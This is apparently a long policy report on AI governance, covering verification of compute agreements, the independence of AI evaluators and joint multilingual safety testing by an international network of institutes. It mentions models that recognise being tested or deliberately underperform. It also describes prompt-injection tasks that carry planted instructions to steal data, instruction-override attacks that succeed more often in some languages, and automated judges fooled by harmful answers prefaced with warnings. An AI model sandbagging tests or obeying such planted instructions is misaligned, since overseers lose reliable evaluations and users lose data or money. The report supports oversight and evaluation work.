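Inspectors can visit a declared site, count the servers and compare serial numbers with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as possible today, but says it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also cannot tell by looking at a rack of servers whether it is training a prohibited model or running a permitted one. Video tours directed by an inspector are cheaper, but make it easier for the operator to keep things out of view. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that they can admit inspectors later.

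Researchers propose using signed records to show what a chip has been doing without revealing trade secrets. The chip computes a hash, a short string that is a fingerprint of the model and code it is running, and signs it with a secret key. The inspector can't work out the model or code from the hash. If the operator later has to reveal them to a trusted computer, it can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered them.

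Some leading chips already have the security features needed to check compliance, but these may not withstand a determined state. Chinese and American inspectors would have to trust chips designed by each other's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They also expect that new security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

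Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The gateway overwrites parts of the traffic that could hide messages, sends the data on at fixed intervals so that timing can't carry a signal, and gives the inspector a hash of the content. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

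The inspector can then pick hashes at random and require the operator to prove, inside a secure facility, that the traffic came from declared work. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record. The same calculation applies when a model fails every run in a series of tests.

Language models leave a gap in this design because their answers can vary slightly for innocent reasons, and an operator could use that variation to send a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could smuggle about 40 megabits a second out of a site with 200,000 chips, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway also can't stop secret training inside the building, since it is meant to make the results hard to take out. Their simulation ran at about 39 megabits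 a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

A verifier could check an operator's account of a training job by re-running part of it. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so the verifier could start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the next copy. Small differences in how chips round numbers can prevent an exact match. The verifier must therefore either allow some deviation, which a dishonest operator could exploit, or require software that gives identical results every time. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect data and code written to fool such a check.

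Even a perfect match doesn't show whether the same chips also ran other jobs. So the verifier also has to compare the total declared work with what the site could have done, using power meters to judge how busy it was. If the 10,000-chip site was fully occupied for a month, but its declared jobs account for only 6 × 10^24 of the 10^25 operations it could have performed, the operator has to explain the missing 4 × 10^24.

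This accounting has to be very accurate if the threshold is low. An error of 10% at this site amounts to 10^24 operations a month, enough to hide the largest training run MIRI's limit would allow. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 1% would be enough to hide a run of that size.

### Shared facilities and inside sources

Sometimes the verifier needs to test the model itself, for example to check that it scores below an agreed level on a biological weapons test. The owner would not want to hand over the model, and the verifier would not want to reveal the questions. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard together. The owner sends in the encrypted model, the verifier sends in the secret test, and only the result comes out.

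Such a test would have the same weaknesses as any other evaluation. For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested or deliberately underperform. The verifier could also write a test that secretly extracts information about the model, so the owner needs some assurance about what the test does. The two sides would also have to agree on a location and on what would happen to the facility if one of them left the agreement.

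Whistleblowers can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but of uncertain value against a state, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99% when 500 people know, but about 18% when only 20 do. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they won't if the state threatens their families. A government could also plant a false report to provoke an inspection of a rival's most sensitive site.

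Whistleblowers are still valuable because they can expose a hidden site that has no gateway, no entry in the register and no unusual cooling equipment. Intelligence agencies can too, although they may be unwilling to show other states their evidence.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors measure the material and compare it with the state's accounts, and cameras and seals help monitor it between visits. Inspectors also take samples from surfaces and study satellite images to look for undeclared activity. If they can't resolve a discrepancy, the agency's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*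 (Krawec, 2026) examines each tool separately for use in AI governance, which is more helpful than asking whether the world needs "an IAEA for AI".

A register of AI chips, backed by inspections, would work much like an inventory of uranium, because the chips are physical, expensive and countable, and come from a handful of factories. Inspectors could also treat a state's refusal to cooperate as grounds for suspicion, even if nobody has found a violation.

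Other parts of nuclear verification carry over badly to AI. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, while the computing needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip that has trained a prohibited model looks like any other chip. A data centre can switch from permitted to prohibited work in minutes, whereas uranium fuel for most power reactors needs further enrichment before it is usable in a bomb. Theft of nuclear material leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

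The political relationship also differs. The IAEA mainly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas the US and China would be checking each other while both continued to build frontier models. That is closer to the Cold War arms-control treaties, which have a mixed record. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

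Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections a year to allow to check a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but visits also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

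### Could verification work within a few years?

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious work. They conclude this even though they assume that developers can spread training across many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly. They put most hope in devices outside the chips. Factories using older technology could make many of these devices, and both sides could supervise production. The first ones might take only several months of focused effort.

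Baker and colleagues are also optimistic about the long run. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network monitors, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that any one of these could verify compliance if states fully developed it, so a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat. But they expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

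States could start checking compliance sooner if they accepted much more intrusion. MIRI's draft would require them to keep chips in monitored facilities, give inspectors continuous physical access, and switch off hardware whose use the inspectors could not verify. Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, though they acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. Switching off chips would reliably stop a training run, but it would be very costly for a country whose companies depend on them.

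Daley doubts that better technology will resolve the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. More detailed records reveal more to a rival, and better AI helps the rival learn more from the same records. Limiting the records protects secrets but leaves doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspection. Shared facilities and hashes are meant to break this cycle, but no rival states have yet tried them on frontier AI.

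Hidden sites are a more immediate obstacle. Network monitors and power meters can't help at a data centre that nobody has found, so several layers of verification offer less protection than they seem to. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips and supervising known sites would remain manageable as thresholds fell, but that finding hidden capacity would not.

How hard it is to verify compliance depends on the computing threshold the agreement sets. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for 29 days, and hiding that many chips is difficult. An agreement that only requires states to declare runs of that size therefore looks feasible within a few years, although a state could still cheat by using 10,000 hidden chips for about nine and a half months. A ban on runs of 10^24 operations is much harder to verify, because a single container of 100 chips could complete one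 in about nine and a half months. There is good reason to want a low threshold, since nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model requires, but verifying it would take a nearly complete inventory of the world's chips.

Compliance checks don't help if the two governments don't want an agreement. Daley notes that a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival advance warning. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the US to threaten trade restrictions to encourage a mutual deal. Such pressure might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese officials that inspections are another way to hold their country back.

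Research can begin before the governments settle this. Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing some of the tools on American export controls first. This would provide practical experience, but China is unlikely to trust a device first used to keep chips out of China. A joint pilot at one ordinary commercial data centre in each country would be a fairer test, especially if each side's experts tried to fool the other's equipment.

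## Who should do the testing, and what keeps them independent?

Test results call for caution when the tester gains from a particular answer, just as rival governments would not take each other's word about a training run. A company that finds its own model safe can start selling it. A consultancy hired to check that finding may win another contract if it agrees, and a government may not want to embarrass an industry it is promoting.

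*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results and report their findings without undue influence, whether from the developer or from whoever provides the computing and model access. Evaluators also need the means to repeat their tests, and arrangements that last. An honest tester may therefore lack independence if, for example, it relies on free computing credits that a company can cancel.

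### Five possible testers

The entries in the table are judgements about typical cases.

| Tester | Knowledge | Access | Conflicts of interest | Legitimacy abroad | Ability to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Highest for their own models | Full, from the start of training | Severe, since a bad result can delay a launch | Low | High, because they have the money |
| Government institutes | High in a few countries, especially on secret threats | By consent, or by law in the EU | Political and national interests | Good among allies, poor among rivals | Slow, because of budgets and clearance |
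| Private auditors | Good on records, uneven on frontier models | Whatever the contract allows | Severe if the developer chooses and pays them | Depends on who licenses them | Highest |
| Non-profit evaluators | High in narrow fields | By invitation | Fewer if they refuse developers' money, but personal ties are common | Moderate | Limited by donations and scarce experts |
| International body | Borrowed from its members at first | None without a treaty or companies' consent | Rivalry between members | Potentially the highest | Slowest |

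Developers have to test their own models even if others do too, because only they can test throughout training and fix problems as they find them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supplement its expertise. But the company often decides whether to invite outside testers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises outside tests of its safeguards only "if we deem" that a deployment warrants them and good testers are available.

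Government institutes can use secret intelligence about likely attackers, but they will struggle to convince their country's rivals. When NIST reported weak results for Kimi K3, for example, a Chinese official could have suspected the US of talking down a competitor, even though UK AISI had taken part in the tests.

Private auditors can raise capital and hire in many countries. Many already know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, but far fewer can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complains that many evaluations look only at performance and miss problems such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

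Non-profit evaluators have shown that they can criticise a company that gives them access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written after METR had seen non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, so in May 2026 it published an updated review alongside the original and advised readers to use the original.

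An international body could have the widest legitimacy, but none of those described so far tests frontier models itself. The best-known industry proposal would not fill this gap. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Other countries might see little difference between such a body and the American industry. Even in a truly international body, membership alone would not make a country's testers independent. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed tests without controlling the infrastructure never got beyond partial independence.

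No candidate does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. Governments are best placed to test for the most secret dangers, private auditors to check records, and non-profits to challenge a company's reasoning. The body that runs a test also doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) treats developing and conducting an evaluation as separate jobs, though it acknowledges that the boundary is sometimes blurred.

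### When the tested company chooses and pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that could not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another that would give it. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky home loans, and investors relied on those grades. When the housing market collapsed, the value of the securities did too.

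Companies that shop around for auditors can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model falls short of a standard, but each auditor has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, a company that hires five and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8^5). If someone else assigns a single auditor, the chance stays at 20%.

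Scale AI, a private company, became an outside evaluator for the US centre when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute, which allowed them to keep bad results private.

In the largest current arrangement, the developer also chooses its evaluator. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, so Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice UK AISI's budget in 2025. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report could therefore put at risk both Accenture's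 fees and its relations with a major supplier.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the same announcement, saying that the money should come from pooled or government sources but that neither existed yet.

### Control over access and publication

Private evaluators and UK AISI both risk losing access if they criticise a company too harshly. Some companies have reportedly also sought control over evaluators' reports. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication.

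The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work, and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, but the ban would make evaluators more dependent on one client and less able to compare companies. Evaluators may also need to know trade secrets to judge a model's risk.

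Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods and what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

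### Staff who know each other

Few people are experts in frontier models, and many of them have worked for the same companies. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to join METR, whose staff investigated the incident. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

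These ties make it harder to persuade sceptics. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. But the ties don't show that anyone softened a finding, and former company staff often understand the models best.

Evaluators may share developers' opinions even when they don't share an employer, and this problem is subtler. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Kalkar and colleagues cite, warn of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers move in the same circles and think alike about risk. They may then overlook the same dangers. This is much harder for an evaluator to disclose than owning shares in a company, because people are often unaware of what they overlook.

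### Political control of the US centre

Government testers avoid dependence on company fees, but a government can redirect them. This may be happening in the United States. In the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 8 November 2026), two former officials said that staff at the US centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

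The centre also had no permanent leader. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, its parent agency, is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had himself invited two White House officials to help manage the centre six months earlier. Others told AP that the move could bring the centre more prominence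 and perhaps more money.

The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre or explain why publication had stopped. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

Coordination has some merit, because a test is useless if nobody with power hears the result. But the centre could brief the White House and still publish its findings. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. AP's report gives no example of this, but outsiders would have little chance of finding one unless the centre published its findings.

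The new reporting line may also make foreign governments doubt that the centre will share bad news about American models. One of the two White House officials it reports to is the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whose office reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI in September to withhold new models from UK AISI.

More than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish its testing framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Publication would give outsiders a standard for judging the centre's work.

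### Minimum conditions for an outside evaluation

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published its own minimum terms in a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has described how it applies the standard. The last column in the table lists remaining weaknesses.

| Area covered by AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice | Remaining weakness |
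|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for a version close to release and one without safety filters, and says publicly if its access fell short | The company can refuse |
| Conflicts of interest | Accepts payment for costs from some companies, discloses it and never lets it depend on results | An evaluator may still want repeat business |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses its methods and writes its own public report, which the developer sees first | The developer may call an embarrassing fact confidential |
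| Open methods and results | States the tests, settings, model versions and period of access | Outsiders can't repeat tests that use private questions |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected trade secrets, and says if the cuts materially affect its conclusions | Readers have to trust that account |

Under AEF-1, evaluators should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally they would see its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to investigate unexpected results. People should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. SecureBio adds that developers may not cut a result merely because it is unfavourable.

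An evaluator can cite the standard when refusing a bad contract, but can't use it to force a company to offer better terms. Refusing works only if no other firm will accept the contract. Companies have some reason to agree to the standard's terms if they want a credible report, but not if they only want a reassuring one.

### Independent verification organisations

Several American proposals would license outside testers as independent verification organisations. These are expert bodies, usually private, that check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and risk. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the laws.

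| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Must developers undergo a check? | Who approves the verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | No | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | No, it sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yes, the large ones, every year from 2028 | Not specified |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | No | Attorney general |
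| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Yes, the largest ones, every six months | Commerce Department |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Yes, every six months | The US centre |

The two federal proposals would have the Commerce Department or the centre itself license private verifiers. If the White House controls the centre, it could influence those verifiers too, by deciding who gets a licence.

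Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which companies pay but do not choose. Suppose a developer needs a check of its safeguards against hacking. The process would be roughly as follows:

1. An oversight body approves organisations for particular kinds of work after checking their expertise, security and quality controls. Approval to assess AI tutors in schools would not cover hacking tests.
2. A separately governed fund, which collects compulsory fees from companies, invites bids. Each bidder submits a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the access it needs.
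3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects inadequate bids, then chooses by rotation or competition. The developer can object to a documented conflict or a lack of skills, but can't pick the replacement.
4. The chosen organisation does the work. An arbiter settles disputes over access, and "insufficient evidence" is a valid finding, so a developer can't get a pass by withholding information.
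5. The fund pays for completed stages of the work, whatever the result.
6. The developer and the oversight body receive the full report. The public gets a statement of what the check covered, its overall result and its limits.
7. The oversight body reviews a sample of checks, some chosen at random, and can withdraw its approval from poor performers.

A lottery would be simpler than a competition and harder to manipulate, but it needs enough qualified firms. Suppose eight firms can test safeguards against hacking, but four are disqualified because they sell other services to the developer and two because they have just hired some of its staff. Only two can enter the draw, so the developer has an even chance of guessing the winner.

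Fixed terms could protect verifiers as well as committee members. A firm with a single three-year term would have no renewal to lose by criticising the developer. But each new team would have to learn how the company's models work, which is Anthropic's stated reason for wanting to approve new firms' reports. A fixed term could also protect the head of a government centre, provided the law limited the grounds for dismissal.

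The proposal is weaker on publication, because a short public statement may reveal less than METR and SecureBio already publish. A law could give verifiers the right to publish their main findings and let the arbiter decide which details count as trade secrets.

### What critics say about verification organisations

Kalkar and colleagues support the idea but think most current plans are too narrow, because they concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. Their example is a bill drafted by Anthropic, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of disaster, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The bill would leave out more common harms in places such as schools and workplaces. But a wider remit would give the few qualified evaluators even more work. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field,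 which could gain from a larger market.

Another objection is that audits could create false confidence. Keller Scholl argued this in *Transformer* in July, citing credit ratings as a warning. According to a study for the Virginia legislature, a verifier who sees only what the developer chooses to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". A licence doesn't solve this unless it includes a right to see the evidence.

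Regulators could also start licensing evaluators before anyone knows how to judge the applicants. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. They suggest that regulators begin by checking what they can now, such as expertise and quality controls, and require proven test methods later. Early licences would then be fairly weak evidence that a firm's tests work.

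### Illinois's audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. California and New York had already passed similar laws without this requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They will need an annual audit from 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

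Each developer must publish a framework covering matters such as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The auditor checks compliance, but this doesn't establish whether the company's own tests and thresholds are any good.

Under Illinois's law, the developer hires its own auditor, as banks did with rating agencies. The law tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. As with the EU's code, someone will have to decide whether the audit fee itself makes the auditor dependent. Illinois has not said which authority, if any, will approve auditors.

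The penalties are modest. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.03% of revenue, whereas the EU can fine a provider up to 3%.

An annual audit will also often come too late to stop a release. Kalkar and colleagues cite a count showing that leading developers release a new model about every two months, so each audit could cover around six releases. That delay may be acceptable for checking whether a company keeps its promises.

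## How do countries share testing work, and what has joint testing shown?

An auditor under the Illinois law checks a developer for one American state, but people use that developer's models nearly everywhere. Other governments can repeat the work, do without it or share it. The most developed attempt at sharing is the Network, whose members have published three joint exercises. Members learned a lot about testing in many languages, but the exercises did not establish whether two institutes running the same test would get the same result.

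### The Network and who is outside it

The Network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and focused its work on the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The UK became coordinator. In its announcement, the UK government describes this role as helping to shape rigorous methods and does not mention any power to order a test or settle a dispute about a result.

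Members can agree on methods more easily than on which models are too dangerous to release, so the new focus may help governments with very different views on regulation keep working together.

China is the most important country outside the Network, because its developers make leading open-weight models such as Kimi K3. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the US centre takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence", so an invitation to China looks unlikely. Members can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but they can't count on getting access before release. India is also outside the Network, although the Network has tested models in two Indian languages. Kenya is the only African member, and no members are from Latin America or the Middle East.

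### The three joint exercises

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual and cyber exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the multilingual part | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for hacking |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
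| Size | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 hacking tasks |

The pilot was a proof of concept for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents the pilot as a first step towards best practice. Adan and colleagues report that the US institute tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages, and that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

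*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part of the February 2025 exercise. Testers asked two open-weight models for help with violent crime, other crime, privacy breaches and intellectual property violations. They also tried to get the models to break their rules. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the grades. By the human grading, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. In the cyber part of the exercise, the UK ran the tests, France supplied its own benchmark, and Japan and Korea translated test material.

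For the agent exercise, members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the agent could leak a secret by mistake, for example by posting a list of tweets that included a password. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could harm a real person. This was a sensible precaution, given UK AISI's incident a year later.

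The simulations also caused problems. The simulated GitHub search tool did not accept GitHub's usual search commands, so agents that used them made no progress. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, including one that created a false identity as asked and then advised using such simulations "responsibly and ethically".

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's role. The two models succeeded in about 68% and 57% of attempts on 79 easier tasks, and in about 11% and 8% on 40 professional-level tasks. Neither the wording of the prompt nor the loss of one tool had a significant effect, so the choice of benchmark mattered far more.

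Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process added almost no successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and UK AISI later found that it did not.

Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise as of October 2026, so the newest joint results are more than a year old. Since that last exercise, members have mainly written guidance, including NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), discussed earlier.

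### How much the language mattered

In the multilingual exercise, every language's average result was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result for both models. But attempts to override a model's instructions succeeded much more often in some languages than in English. In Japan's tests, they worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Korean testers found 98 cases in which such an attack worked only in Korean and 29 in which it worked only in English. On privacy questions, however, both models did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points.

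The agents did worse overall. The stronger one behaved acceptably in 33 to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one in 14 to 35%. With 156 tasks and one run of each, chance can shift a score near 50% by about 8 points either way, so small gaps between languages could be noise. The stronger agent's gap of about 25 points between English and Telugu is too large to dismiss as noise.

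Comparing results on the same task in two languages gives clearer evidence. Korean testers compared 239 pairs of results. In 50 pairs, the agent passed in English and failed in Korean, while the reverse happened in 9. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the language made no difference.

One of Kenya's tasks shows why it helps to have several countries write tests. It was a realistic local fraud in which the agent had to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and get a customer to enter their mobile-money PIN on a fake website. Both agents refused in English, but Canada's Telugu speakers found that both complied in Telugu, a language spoken mostly in India.

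A higher score can be misleading, though. On tasks involving sensitive information, the weaker agent scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's testers suspected that it was worse at following the planted instructions in Farsi, and expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. The overall pass rate also drops when an agent can't complete a harmless task. France therefore recommended a separate score for each type of task, and Korea recommended reporting refusals separately.

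### Would two institutes get the same result?

The joint exercises came close to measuring how much the institutes' results agreed. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with nearly the same settings. In their main findings, Vij and colleagues compare languages and models but give no figure for the difference between institutes. In the hacking tests, three institutes started from a common baseline and then changed different settings. This was an efficient way to learn which settings matter, but it didn't measure agreement between the institutes.

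Some differences came from how the countries counted. For the stronger agent's English tasks, Canada reports a pass rate of 57.1%, Korea 59.5% and France 60%, probably because they left out different cases that nobody could judge. The gap is small, but if a law required a 58% pass rate, the agent would fail by Canada's count and pass by the other two.

A larger discrepancy is in the results for Mandarin, which Australia graded. In the main findings, disagreement between human graders and the automated judges ranges from 15 to 41% across all languages, while Australia's figures for Mandarin range from 34 to 65%. Australia seems to have included cases that people marked as impossible to judge, which the main findings exclude. The figures can't be compared directly, even though members shared the tasks, the software and the grading guide.

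### Why automated scoring failed most in three languages

Seah and colleagues report that the automated judges were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili on most kinds of task. The table shows how often two judges disagreed with human graders, using figures from the countries that studied each language. In Telugu, each judge disagreed with the human graders in 35 to 40% of cases overall.

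| Language | Fraud, larger judge | Fraud, smaller judge | Leaks, larger judge | Leaks, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |

The judges' language skills partly explain this. The smaller judge's developer says the model supports only English. In one task, both agents gave a customer fraudulent payment instructions in English and Telugu. The smaller judge correctly failed the English version but passed the Telugu one.

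The agents' behaviour was also harder to grade in these languages. In Telugu, the stronger agent carried out part of a harmful request in 36% of fraud tasks, compared with 14% in English. Human graders counted partial compliance as a failure, while the judges sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished the task. In Kiswahili fraud tasks, the smaller judge's grades differed from the human grades on 22% of the stronger agent's runs and 53% of the weaker agent's. The weaker agent often asked for more information instead of clearly refusing, and tended to switch to English.

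Translation caused more half-finished runs. Canada's testers wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the task and the tool, but agents sometimes converted a name back into English letters, so the tool found no match.

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed. One way to do so would be to translate the record of a single run into several languages and have the same judge grade every version. Any difference in the grades would come from the judge or the translation, because the agent's actions would be identical.

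In the multilingual exercise, the judge disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six languages. Kiswahili was not one of them, and disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%. The agent exercise used different judges and harder tasks, but the way people graded may also have contributed to the change. According to Japan's team, graders in the multilingual exercise could see the judge's verdict, which may have influenced their own. In the agent exercise, members kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet.

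A low rate of disagreement can also hide serious errors. Japan compared human and automated grades for 800 answers in Japanese, and the grades agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 93% of cases. But the automated judge passed 59 of the 111 answers that people found unacceptable. It often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful advice. It rejected none of the acceptable answers, so a tester could trust its rejections but would still need people to check the answers it passed.

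Human grades are also an imperfect standard. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

### Five ways to share the work

A government can fairly easily use another country's testing software, but these results suggest it should be more careful about relying on that country's conclusions.

| Way to share | What members must agree on | What secrecy prevents | What a small country gains |
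|---|---|---|---|
| Common software | Task formats, settings and records | Open sharing of dangerous test tasks | Working tools without years of development |
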